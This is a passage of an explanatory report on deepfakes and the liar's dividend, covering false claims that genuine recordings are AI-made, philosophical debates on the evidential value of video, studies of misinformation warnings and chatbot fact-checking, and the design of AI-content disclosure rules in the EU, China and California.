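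The warning was true and did not mention the clip below it. A politician could make the same general statement in an interview and raise doubt without telling a lie that anyone could check. Both experiments ran in 2020, when deepfakes were much less familiar. A single warning might add less suspicion now because viewers are already more suspicious. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims about video may become more persuasive as awareness of deepfakes grows.

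### Denials in courts and politics

The family of Walter Huang, who died when a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in California, wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded remarks, including a 2016 interview in which he said that Teslas could already drive more safely than a person. According to an April 2023 Reuters report, Tesla's lawyers responded that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. They made this general point without showing that anyone had faked the recordings in question. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people disown whatever they had said in public.

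The calculation supports the judge. Musk gave the interview in front of an audience at a conference. A reader who was 99.9% sure that the recording was genuine should still be 99.8% sure after a full denial, and the lawyers had not gone that far. The existence of Musk deepfakes is a good reason to doubt an unsourced clip from an anonymous account, but it has almost no bearing on a recording of a public interview.

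Claiming that evidence is fake can give a party a procedural advantage in court even if the judges reject the claim, presumably because the other side must then spend time and money proving that the file is authentic. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, gives hypothetical examples such as a commander who says that somebody cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order, and a militia leader who says that opponents planted a video. In an actual US case, according to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged with taking a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, argued that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. A jury convicted Reffitt in 2022.

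Outside court, people may reject a false claim that a recording is AI-made. In June 2023, somebody leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressing views about the 2018 revolution that many Sudanese found objectionable. Ardol replied on Twitter that AI had generated it, noting that samples of the speakers' voices were publicly available. Investigations found that the recording was genuine. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's tweet. About 91% expressed distrust of the denial and 2% accepted it.

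Many of the sceptics noted that voices overlapped and that the speakers used inside jokes and local slang, which they thought was beyond AI at the time. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. The argument from the audio was reasonable in 2023 but weakens each time voice cloning improves, whereas a politician's record of honesty remains useful evidence. The most-liked replies to an unpopular politician are weak evidence of what the wider public thought. Mohamed also counted distrust of the statement as a whole, so some of the 91% may have had no view about the audio.

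Mohamed thinks most commenters relied on what they already believed, and replies to an actual fake support this reading. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to order attacks on civilians. Although 82% of the top replies distrusted the post, only about a tenth of the reasons they gave mentioned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the orders. People who reject a fake for the wrong reasons will reject genuine evidence for the same reasons when it embarrasses their side.

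### Doubt without a liar

Sometimes the audience itself dismisses genuine evidence as AI-made. According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, which draws on coverage in The New York Times, fake videos spread so widely during the 2026 Iran war that people wrongly identified genuine ones as AI-generated, including one of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Stuart Thompson and Tiffany Hsu reported in that newspaper on 17 March that Netanyahu had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was causing doubt about what was real.

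Something similar had happened in Gabon, where opponents claimed that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues note that the claim helped to spur a failed military coup. In both countries, a leader could not convince the public that a video was real just by posting it. A second video is weak evidence to someone who thinks the first was fake, because anyone who could fake the first could also fake the second. Evidence from people with no stake in the matter, such as foreign reporters who have met the leader, should be more convincing.

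Real and false material circulated from the start of the riots in France in October 2026. Protests over living costs had turned violent, and police arrested nearly 2,400 people on 17 October. In a national address the next day, President Emmanuel Macron spoke of the anger and shame people felt at the images of the violence, according to The Straits Times' *Macron denounces ‘unbridled’ violence as France hit by new clashes* (2026). He did not dispute that town halls had burned.

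Three days later, in Qatar, Macron criticised foreign leaders, including Donald Trump, for blaming the riots on Muslim migrants. He also said that AI-generated images had circulated of scenes that never happened in France. He did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to the Associated Press report *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (ABC News, 2026).

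He was right on the general point. The same day, Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) debunked a viral picture of two pensioners in their underwear. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, later checked other supposed riot footage for the Australian news agency AAP and found that it was AI-generated or old and unrelated. But a great deal of footage was genuine. A Reuters team reviewed dozens of clips of the unrest, attended hearings for 26 defendants and interviewed more than 50 people, including police officers and protesters, for an investigation that appears in Ya Libnan's *How anti-government protests spiraled out of control in France* (2026).

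Macron's remarks are a poor example of the liar's dividend in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that he called a genuine recording fake. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the narrower criticism that a vague allegation can cast doubt on far more material than the speaker meant to challenge. Someone who had filmed police beating a protester might now have to defend the recording before anyone would discuss what it showed.

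Readers can limit that damage by treating such a remark as information about how common fakes are. Suppose someone thought that 10% of unsourced riot clips were fake, and Macron's statement raised that estimate to 20%. Their confidence that a typical unsourced clip is real should fall from 90% to 80%. Their confidence in a clip that Reuters had matched to a street and a time should hardly change, because that checking already allowed for fakes.

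People's confidence that the riots happened should not change either. If three clips posted by unconnected people each had a 20% chance of being fake, the chance that all three were fake would be 0.8%. That chance would be higher if the accounts that posted them were pushing the same story, so it is worth checking who posted each one. Court hearings and burnt buildings are also evidence of the riots, and they don't depend on the clips.

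### What a framed person can show

A calibrated reader should also look at whether a claim that something is fake comes with evidence that can be checked. Police in Pennsylvania once accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a deepfake of them vaping. Ternovski and colleagues recount that forensic experts found no sign of manipulation in the video, and that the arresting officer had relied on the "naked eye". An official's claim of fakery deserves the same scrutiny as a suspect's. In this case, the mistaken claim harmed the woman the police accused.

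People who have been framed can often offer more than a denial, such as the original footage that somebody altered or a witness who was with them elsewhere. We keep the earlier assumption that all framed people deny and half of guilty people do. We also assume that 60% of framed people can produce such evidence, and that 5% of guilty people produce something that looks as good.

A denial with evidence is then 12 times as likely from a framed person as from a guilty one. It should lower a 95% belief that the video is genuine to about 61%, and an 80% belief to 25%. 40% of framed people and 45% of guilty ones now give a bare denial, so it should raise an 80% belief only slightly, to about 82%. These rates are invented. A private person framed by a stranger may have less evidence to offer than a politician with a staff and a public diary.

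A framed person needs time to gather evidence, and in the first hours after a video appears they may have only their word. An early denial should lower the confidence of a reader who was 80% sure the video was real to about 67%. If two weeks pass and the person still hasn't produced evidence they could reasonably be expected to have, the reader should regain most of the lost confidence.

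## Keeping doubt from spreading to true information

Someone who learns that a video was fake may start to doubt that video, the account that posted it, or video in general. Doubting video in general does the most harm because it also lowers belief in genuine footage. If enough people reacted that way, they would weaken their society's epistemic security, which is its members' ability to reliably produce, share and recognise good information even when somebody is trying to mislead them. Seger and colleagues set out this idea in the 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*.

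Unreliable provenance signals mainly make it harder for people to recognize true information. A reporter can still find out whether trains can cross a bridge, but without a label, the reporter's photograph is harder to tell from a fake. *Real Fakes*, a philosophical paper on online misinformation, distinguishes the false beliefs that fakes promote from the true beliefs they suppress. It adds that fakes can weaken the grounds for a true belief so much that the person holding it no longer knows it to be true.

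### What recordings lose when faking is easy

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep people honest in two ways. They correct false statements, as when Richard Nixon, after months of denials, handed over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. They also make people more careful, because anyone describing a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks the second effect matters more.

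Deepfakes could undo both through what Rini calls backstop crises, which are public disputes over whether a recording is real. After enough of these disputes, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever supplied it. Recordings could then no longer settle disagreements between witnesses, and speakers would have less reason to tell the truth. Rini considers this reflexive distrust a greater danger than belief in any particular fake.

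The philosopher Don Fallis describes a loss that comes in degrees. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that videos carry less information as fakes become more common. The argument draws on Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, which measures the information a signal carries about an event by how far it changes the event's probability:

information (in bits) = log₂ (probability of the event given the video / probability before seeing it)

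Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an event happened, and a 50% chance that a video of it would appear if it had. The table shows how much a video should change that viewer's estimate that the event happened.

| Chance that a convincing video appears if the event did not happen | Chance that the event happened, given the video | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 3.3 bits |
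| 5% | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 50% | 10% | 0 bits |

At a 5% rate of fakes, the video is still useful evidence but no longer settles the question. Fallis put the point more starkly in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), predicting that cheap deepfakes would make videos no better as evidence than drawings.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini misunderstands why recordings deserved trust. On this view, people could rely on news photographs because the profession punished fakers, and the camera alone never guaranteed accuracy. Faking was common before those norms existed. In 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris Commune leaders onto actors' bodies and sold the results as photographs of atrocities. Some footage of the Spanish-American War in 1898 showed toy boats.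 Deepfakes therefore make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, and Habgood-Coote would put more effort into reforming the media and enforcing norms than into building detectors.

Habgood-Coote described most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and stressed how much skill and computing power a good one took. Neither is true of AI images in 2026, and in the newsletter experiment described earlier, people called a real press photograph AI-made as often as its AI counterpart. The argument about norms still works when fakes are good, but it depends on whether the norms constrain the people who post them. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but someone posting anonymously can open a new account under another name.

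In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis with examples from biology. Harmless milk snakes deter predators by copying the stripes of venomous coral snakes, which works only while enough striped snakes are dangerous. Animal signals stay reliable because senders and receivers share interests, because faking is difficult or disadvantageous, or because other animals punish cheats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that some of the equivalent safeguards for photographs and video may be weakening, but expect both to remain reliable. AI has made faking much easier and cheaper, so their optimism now depends mostly on shared interests and punishment.

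Their comparison also suggests how much doubt a viewer can tolerate. Pollinators may keep visiting flowers even when many have no pollen, provided that a wasted visit costs little. A viewer should likewise act on a video when

chance it is genuine × benefit of acting > chance it is fake × cost of being fooled

If one flood video in five is fake, a driver should still avoid a road shown under water, because a detour takes only a few minutes. Someone watching a video appeal for a bank transfer should require a much higher chance that the video is real before sending money.

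Other philosophers disagree about whether there is a problem. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini and Fallis, partly because deepfake technology seemed poorly suited to producing believable political misinformation. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares viewers to a driver who admires the one real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. According to one theory of knowledge, the driver does not know that it is a barn, because the belief could easily have been wrong. The same theory implies that people cannot gain knowledge from online videos, though Matthews also considers two rival theories that might avoid this conclusion. The comparison depends heavily on which videos are counted, since a careful broadcaster's website may have very few fakes even if the internet as a whole has many.

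The three main accounts lead to different expectations. If Rini is right, recordings should lose their power to overrule a person's word. If Fallis is right, they should lose it in proportion to the number of fakes, and if Habgood-Coote is right, the loss should depend on who published the recording. The American denial experiments in the previous section are evidence against a general collapse, because politicians who called a video fake mostly gained little by it. But the arguments over Netanyahu's videos look very much like a backstop crisis.

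Rini could accept that viewers will learn to trust some publishers more than others and still argue that something has been lost, because trusting a publisher means taking somebody's word. Habgood-Coote answers that people's testimony can be checked against other people's, so no single kind of evidence has to support all the rest. This seems right when witnesses are independent. A bystander with no stake in a dispute can still expose a politician's lie, even if viewers have to trust the bystander.

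### Separating doubt from discernment

Whether doubt helps depends on where it falls. Suppose that a warning lowers the share of false claims people believe by f percentage points and the share of true claims by t, and that a share s of all claims are false. The warning raises the number of correct judgments only if

s × f > (1 − s) × t

If half of the claims are false, as in many experiments, a warning improves accuracy as long as it lowers belief in false claims more than belief in true ones. If 10% are false, it has to lower belief in false claims more than nine times as much. A warning that lowers both by 10 percentage points has no effect on accuracy in a test where half of the claims are false, but in a feed where 10% are false, readers make eight fewer correct judgments per hundred.

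In an early experiment on doubt caused by deepfakes, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Some saw short edits that didn't reveal the video was fake, and others saw the full clip, in which the actor Jordan Peele reveals that he supplied the voice. People who saw the deceptive edits were no more likely to be deceived, but more of them were unsure whether the video was real. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

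Vaccari and Chadwick randomised which clip people saw, not how unsure they felt, so their evidence that a clip can raise uncertainty is stronger than their evidence that uncertainty lowers trust. Lower trust in news on social media might also be sensible, depending on what people see there. Researchers have to measure belief in particular true stories to find out whether doubt has spread too far.

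*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three lowered belief in false information but also made accurate information less credible.

Inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they meet them, has a mixed record. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of inoculation games that found people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false, and a later meta-analysis that did find an improvement in telling them apart. In another trial, inoculation against emotional language helped only when the researchers also prompted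 people to think about accuracy.

### A briefing on how false claims persuade

Guo and colleagues wrote a briefing to help people direct their suspicion at the right things. They first analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages, and sorted the ways those claims persuade into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fear and fabrication. The briefing described these patterns and included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

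They tested the briefing on simulated people first. GPT-4o-mini played 50 American adults, using profiles built from survey answers, and rated 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true ones on a seven-point scale. They then recruited 749 real American adults. About 150 received the full briefing and about 150 received none. Each of the 749 rated 20 of the 280 claims. The table shows how much the full briefing widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

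| Who rated the claims | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Simulated adults (GPT-4o-mini) | +1.29 |
| Real adults, all claims | +0.23 (could be chance) |
| Real adults, unfamiliar claims | +0.42 |
| Real adults, familiar claims | +0.04 (could be chance) |

The average gain among real people was less than a fifth of the gain among simulated readers, which is a good reason not to judge such briefings by simulation. A secondary measure was slightly more encouraging, as the chance that a person would rate a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%.

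The result on unfamiliar claims matters most, because fact-checks are scarcest for new claims, but it is uncertain for two reasons. Participants reported how familiar they were with each topic after reading the briefing, which may have affected their answers. Also, 85% of those given lessons on persuasive techniques finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, so those who remained in that group may have been more motivated.

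There is better evidence that the briefing does not make people cynical about true claims. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, including three that received other briefings, while the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. If the briefing really has no effect on belief in true claims (t = 0), it helps however rare false claims are. But the test was designed only to rule out changes larger than 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller drop. The "AI-generated" labels in an earlier section lowered belief by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

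The reminder may be essential to the briefing. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the readers and received the list of techniques without the reminder, it lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones, so the gap between them halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap widened to 1.96. Guo and colleagues did not find this loss in real people who received the list alone, but Hoes and colleagues found it with other methods, and the reminder adds only one sentence.

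### Asking a chatbot what is true

Readers who are unsure about a story can also ask an AI system. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied the effects of doing this repeatedly. Their 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four news items, half of them fabricated, discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone.

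Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help. On the new items that followed, accuracy fell over the four weeks and ended 15.3 points below its starting level. Almost all of the fall came from fabricated items, on which accuracy dropped by about 26 points, while accuracy on real news barely changed. Participants were therefore accepting more fabricated items rather than becoming cynical about news in general.

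The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so tiredness after long conversations could explain some of the decline. Scores at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell less, by 6.8 points, which could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that participants learned no lasting skill, since the data show no sign of improvement.

People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own if their chatbot asked guiding questions, and worse if it gave away the answer at the start. The style of conversation may explain this, but these are exploratory correlations from a small sample, and more capable participants may have prompted better questions from the chatbot.

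The researchers also removed the six of 55 news items that their chatbot had misjudged, so participants, unlike users of ordinary chatbots, never had to decide when to overrule it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several AI models had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. A chatbot's answer is a reason to look at the sources it cites, and is weak evidence if it cites none.

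### Doubt outside the laboratory

*Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026) reports surveys of 1,003 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, the more often people said they had seen campaign material they suspected was synthetic, the less confidence they had in the election results.

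The surveys cannot show whether suspected exposure to AI material or doubt about elections came first. Seeing AI material may make people doubt elections, but people who already think an election is rigged may also be quicker to call a campaign video fake. General distrust of politics could also lead people to give both answers. The surveys measured only suspected exposure, and earlier sections showed that suspicion is only weakly related to actual AI use. If suspicion does lower confidence, that could hurt even a campaign that used no AI.

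British polling gives similar results and has the same weakness. *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (Gulf Today, 2026) reports a YouGov poll for Full Fact in which 48% of people thought political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. This low confidence fits the experiments well, but people's accounts of why their trust changed are poor evidence of the cause, and the trust question covered political misinformation of every kind, not just AI-generated content.

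Fact-checkers' records show more directly what people encounter, though they are not a random sample. By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). That share may have risen because AI fakes are eye-catching or easy to debunk, and so more likely to be checked. Some AI fakes may also have replaced older kinds, such as mislabelled photographs, without adding to the total.

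Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed the harm that 112 AI-generated items could do. People in Britain had seen them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The assessors judged that 94 of the items gave a substantially false or misleading impression. They judged that 46 of the 112 (41%) could plausibly contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. These are judgments about possible harm in a selection of examples, so the 41% cannot be applied to AI misinformation in general.

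A fabricated clip gives viewers a good reason to distrust the account that posted it, a slight reason to distrust similar unsourced clips, and almost no reason to distrust a court judgment or a weather forecast. The report counts all 94 misleading items as adding to the public's reasons to distrust information, but this is true only in a narrow sense. None of these surveys measured how far people's doubt spreads beyond the account, which is what matters for epistemic security.

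### Known sources, corroboration and institutions

When viewers cannot tell from a video itself whether it is genuine, they can consider who published it. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 news clips, of which 200 are fake. Established outlets published 500 of the clips, including five of the fakes, and unknown accounts published the other 500, including 195 fakes. A viewer who has heard that a fifth of clips are fake may give every clip an 80% chance of being genuine. That is too low for clips from the outlets, of which 99% are genuine, and too high for clips from the unknown accounts, of which 61% are.

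This also answers part of Fallis's concern. How much information a clip carries depends on how often its publisher shows things that never happened, so fakes elsewhere on the internet need not reduce it. But viewers have to confirm that the clip came from that publisher. Finding it on the publisher's own site is a better check than looking for a logo, which anyone can add to a video.

Naming a source does not guarantee that people will use it. In the newsletter experiment, crediting the press photographer did little to convince people that the real picture was authentic. To use a credit line, readers must notice the name, recognise it and have a view of the source's record, and many will fail at one of these steps.

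The second check is corroboration. In the example behind the table above, one video raised the probability of an event from 10% to 53% when the rate of fakes was 5%. A second video from an independent witness, with the same error rates, would raise it to 92%. Reposts of the first video would leave it at 53%, however many there were.

There is some evidence that checking other sources about an item works better than examining the item itself more closely. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar site to see what others said about it, and they reached better-supported conclusions in less time. The researchers compared occupations rather than assigning people to a method, so the fact-checkers may have had other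 advantages.

Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their chatbot on a handful of news items before the study. With the prompt they eventually chose, it classified 78.5% of items correctly when it could search for the headline but not see the image, and 42.8% when it could see the image but not search. It classified every item correctly when it could do both. Because the test was tiny and involved an AI system, it is only weak evidence of what would help people.

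Aslett and colleagues also reported in *Nature* in 2024 that searching online to evaluate false news articles made people more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned low-quality sources. A false story repeated across unreliable sites can look corroborated. The risk is probably greatest in the first hours after an event, before reliable reporters have published anything, when a reader may do better to wait than to search.

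Institutions can supply evidence that readers could not gather alone. After the fake picture of the Lancaster bridge appeared, Network Rail could send inspectors to the bridge without having to work out who had made the picture. Passengers could then rely on Network Rail's word that the line was safe. That only helps passengers who trust Network Rail, so a general loss of trust in institutions would do more damage than any one fake. Labarre and Christoffersen found that people who distrusted professional news media were also more tolerant of synthetic campaign material, so the people who object least to such material may also be the least willing to believe a journalist who exposes it.

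## Writing a disclosure rule that allows for error

How much readers can learn from a label depends heavily on the rule behind it. A platform, newsroom or government drafting such a rule has to decide what people must disclose, who marks it, how to word the label, what happens when a label is wrong and how to check that the system works. Lawmakers in the EU, China and California have made these choices differently.

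### The rules now in force

The EU's main disclosure rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply generative AI systems ("providers") must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Organisations and professionals who use the systems ("deployers") must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

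Providers whose systems were already on the market had a four-month grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. It covered only the hidden marks, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), so deployers had to label deepfakes from the start. The guidelines, which are not binding, explain what falls under Article 50. The Commission's separate *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out ways to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Those who haven't signed have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

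Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under Article 50. They fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under its Article 35(1)(k), the measures that very large platforms can take against risks to society include prominently marking realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video, and giving users an easy way to flag them. This covers items made with any tool, but not text. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the marking is not a direct obligation, though official guidance treats it as an expectation. Neither the DSA nor its public guidance specifies how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling.

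Under China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, AI services must put visible labels on content such as chatbot-written text and synthetic faces, and hidden metadata in files. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then label a post as AI-generated if its metadata shows this, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if they find other traces. The measures also forbid people to forge labels maliciously or to harm others through improper labelling. That would apply to someone who marks a rival's genuine work as AI-made, but probably not to a platform that makes an honest mistake.

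California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and run a free detection tool. Under amendments passed in 2025, large platforms must start showing people the available provenance data in 2027, and camera makers must start offering a way to sign genuine recordings in 2028.

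| Rule | Plain text | Errors in labels |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must mark it. Deployers must label public-interest text that no human has reviewed. | Marking must be "reliable", with no maximum error rate |
| EU DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Not covered | Left to platforms |
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels | Ban on forging labels or using them to harm others |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Not covered | Providers must collect feedback on their detection tools |

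### What people must disclose

A rule that requires a label for every use of AI is easy to state, and nobody has to judge whether an item misleads, but the label soon appears on almost everything. Suppose writers used AI for 60 of 100 articles, and AI wrote only five of them outright. If all 60 carry the same label, a labelled article has an 8% chance of being wholly AI-written, compared with 5% for any article. Many readers would assume a much higher chance, since people who see an AI label with no explanation tend to think AI did all the work.

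The European Commission does not require hidden marks for standard editing, such as correcting grammar, translating a text, reducing noise or sharpening a picture. Summaries, and rewrites that change style or meaning, count as AI-generated. The exemption only removes a duty, so companies may still watermark translations and platforms may still label ordinary phone photographs, as earlier examples showed. A drafter who wants labels to stay informative should therefore list the uses that must not trigger a visible label as well as those that must.

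The opposite approach is to label only misleading content. This targets the harm directly, and in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, warnings that a picture could mislead lowered belief more than a plain AI label did. But someone then has to decide what is misleading, and after that it hardly matters whether AI was involved, since a false caption on a real photograph deserves the same warning.

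Giving that decision to a government carries its own risks. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, counted 151 national laws against false information online by 2023, up from 45 in 2016. Less free countries tended to adopt them first. Well-meaning officials can also draw the line badly. A public education campaign in Singapore gave satire as an example of the fake news a new law would target, and the organisers had to correct it.

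The EU requires deployers to label AI images, audio and video that resemble real or plausible people, places or events if some of the likely audience would mistake them for authentic. The rule applies whether or not the deployer intends to deceive, and deployers must consider children and older people who may see the item. An AI video of a politician giving a speech needs a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Evidently satirical or artistic works still need disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil them.

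This seems the best available test for pictures, because it requires labels where viewers might otherwise treat a fabrication as evidence. It still leaves hard cases between "real" and "fake". Sekwenz mentions beauty filters, background extension and face-swapping, and argues for finer categories.

Text is harder because a paragraph does not look authentic or inauthentic, so the EU rule depends on the subject and on who has checked it. AI-generated text on politics, health, the environment or similar matters needs a label unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system review the text is not enough. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption lapses. The publisher should also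 make contact details for the responsible person or organisation easy to find.

Under this rule, an unlabelled news article may lawfully be written entirely by AI. European readers can therefore infer very little about an article's origin from a missing label, even if every publisher obeys the law. A visible label is more informative because it implies that nobody qualified has checked the text or that nobody has taken responsibility for it. That bears on accuracy, but the label mentions only AI. "Written by AI, not checked by an editor" would be more useful to readers, unless the publisher is voluntarily labelling reviewed text.

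A newsroom has to decide whether to go beyond the law and disclose AI use in articles that its editors have reviewed. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that disclosure could reduce readers' trust. A reasonable policy is to disclose when the AI's role affects what the article is worth to a reader. An invented quotation or a synthetic "eyewitness" account should never run, a machine translation of an interview should carry a note, and a corrected comma doesn't need one. The newsroom should also record who checked each AI-assisted article and when, since it may have to show that the review was real.

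The EU's visible-label duty has another large gap. It exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, including those who post deepfakes on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so the duty covers influencers but not hobbyists. Deepfakes and public-interest texts made before 2 August 2026 need no label either, unless the text is published later. Platforms therefore have to supply the labels if readers are to see them on most AI content in a feed.

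### Who marks the content

A platform can disclose AI use through creators' statements, automatic marking, or both. Creators can describe exactly what the AI did, but this depends on their honesty, and automatic marking depends on signals that are often missing.

Using both uploader declarations and detectors is better, provided readers can tell them apart. China's three levels roughly do this by varying the wording with the strength of the evidence. Under the EU code, detection tools must indicate whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a deliberate mark. Platforms could do the same in their visible labels. "The uploader says AI made this" and "A detector suspects AI" warrant different amounts of trust, and a single "AI generated" notice hides the difference. However, fewer people may read a longer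 label.

Users' reports are a poor basis for a label. Sekwenz warns that people may be unable to recognise AI content or may misuse accusations strategically, and in the newsletter experiment nearly half of viewers thought a real press photograph was AI-generated. A report should prompt a check, because if enough reports could trigger a label automatically, a politician's supporters could get a genuine recording labelled as AI.

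Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the European Commission's code accepts a watermark alone. It also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, because the results may mislead. OpenAI's test results for edited text, described earlier, support that caution. If 5% of the texts a teacher checks came from OpenAI's model and someone had changed a quarter of the words in the model's texts, only 47% of the texts flagged would actually be its work.

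Restricting access also prevents an author whom an expert has wrongly accused from running the test independently. The code partly addresses this by requiring tools to provide, on request, a signed record of a result with a timestamp and a hash of the text. An author should be able to see that record before answering the accusation.

Checking an unlabelled picture currently means trying one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their tools, for example by adding a readable pointer to the right detector. A clean result should then be more informative, but it still won't rule out systems whose makers add no marks. IPTC (2026) also points out that no existing technique fully meets the AI Act's four requirements that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

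### Marking AI content or vouching for genuine content

A rule can help people prove that their content is genuine instead of looking for AI content. California's upcoming requirement for camera makers takes this approach. Suppose that 5% of photographs in a feed are AI-made, that cameras sign 10% of the genuine ones, and that 0.1% of the AI images wrongly carry a signature. A signature then cuts the chance that a picture is AI-made from 5% to about 0.05%. A missing signature raises it only to 5.5%, so people without a signing camera lose almost nothing.

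If cameras signed 90% of genuine photographs, an unsigned picture would have a 34% chance of being AI-made. Viewers would have good reason to doubt pictures from people who have old phones, use apps that strip metadata, or remove signatures to stay anonymous, as a protester filming the police might. These people would face more doubt as more genuine photographs were signed. A drafter should therefore make signing optional and free, and let people sign without revealing their names.

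A feed that marks both AI-made content and content verified as genuine leaves readers with a third category, unknown, for everything unmarked. Pennycook and colleagues found that unmarked headlines stopped gaining unearned trust once verified headlines also carried a mark, which is an argument for using both. Their experiment tested accuracy rather than origin, though. A signed photograph can still have a false caption, so its mark should read "recorded by a camera" rather than "true".

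The closest equivalent for text to a camera that certifies its own images is a named publisher who accepts responsibility for the text. The EU rule already encourages this by exempting reviewed text from the label. This works even when nobody can establish how much of the text a machine wrote.

### Wording the label

The EU's standard icon shows the letters "AI". The European Commission encourages, but does not require, deployers to say whether AI generated or modified the item and what it changed. In the experiments described earlier, readers reacted differently to mild and strong descriptions of AI's role, so the optional detail may matter more to them than the compulsory letters. A platform or newsroom can go further than the code by putting "modified" or "generated" on the label.

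The code does firmly require that people be able to notice the label immediately, without tapping or searching for it. This would rule out labels that appear only in a post's description, as some on Instagram and YouTube do, if the person posting relied on them to comply. Under the code, the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not to judge trustworthiness. But few people scrolling through a feed will have read the code, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that readers used labels as a shortcut to judge claims anyway. A short addition such as "This label is about how the image was made" might help, though none of the studies described here tested it.

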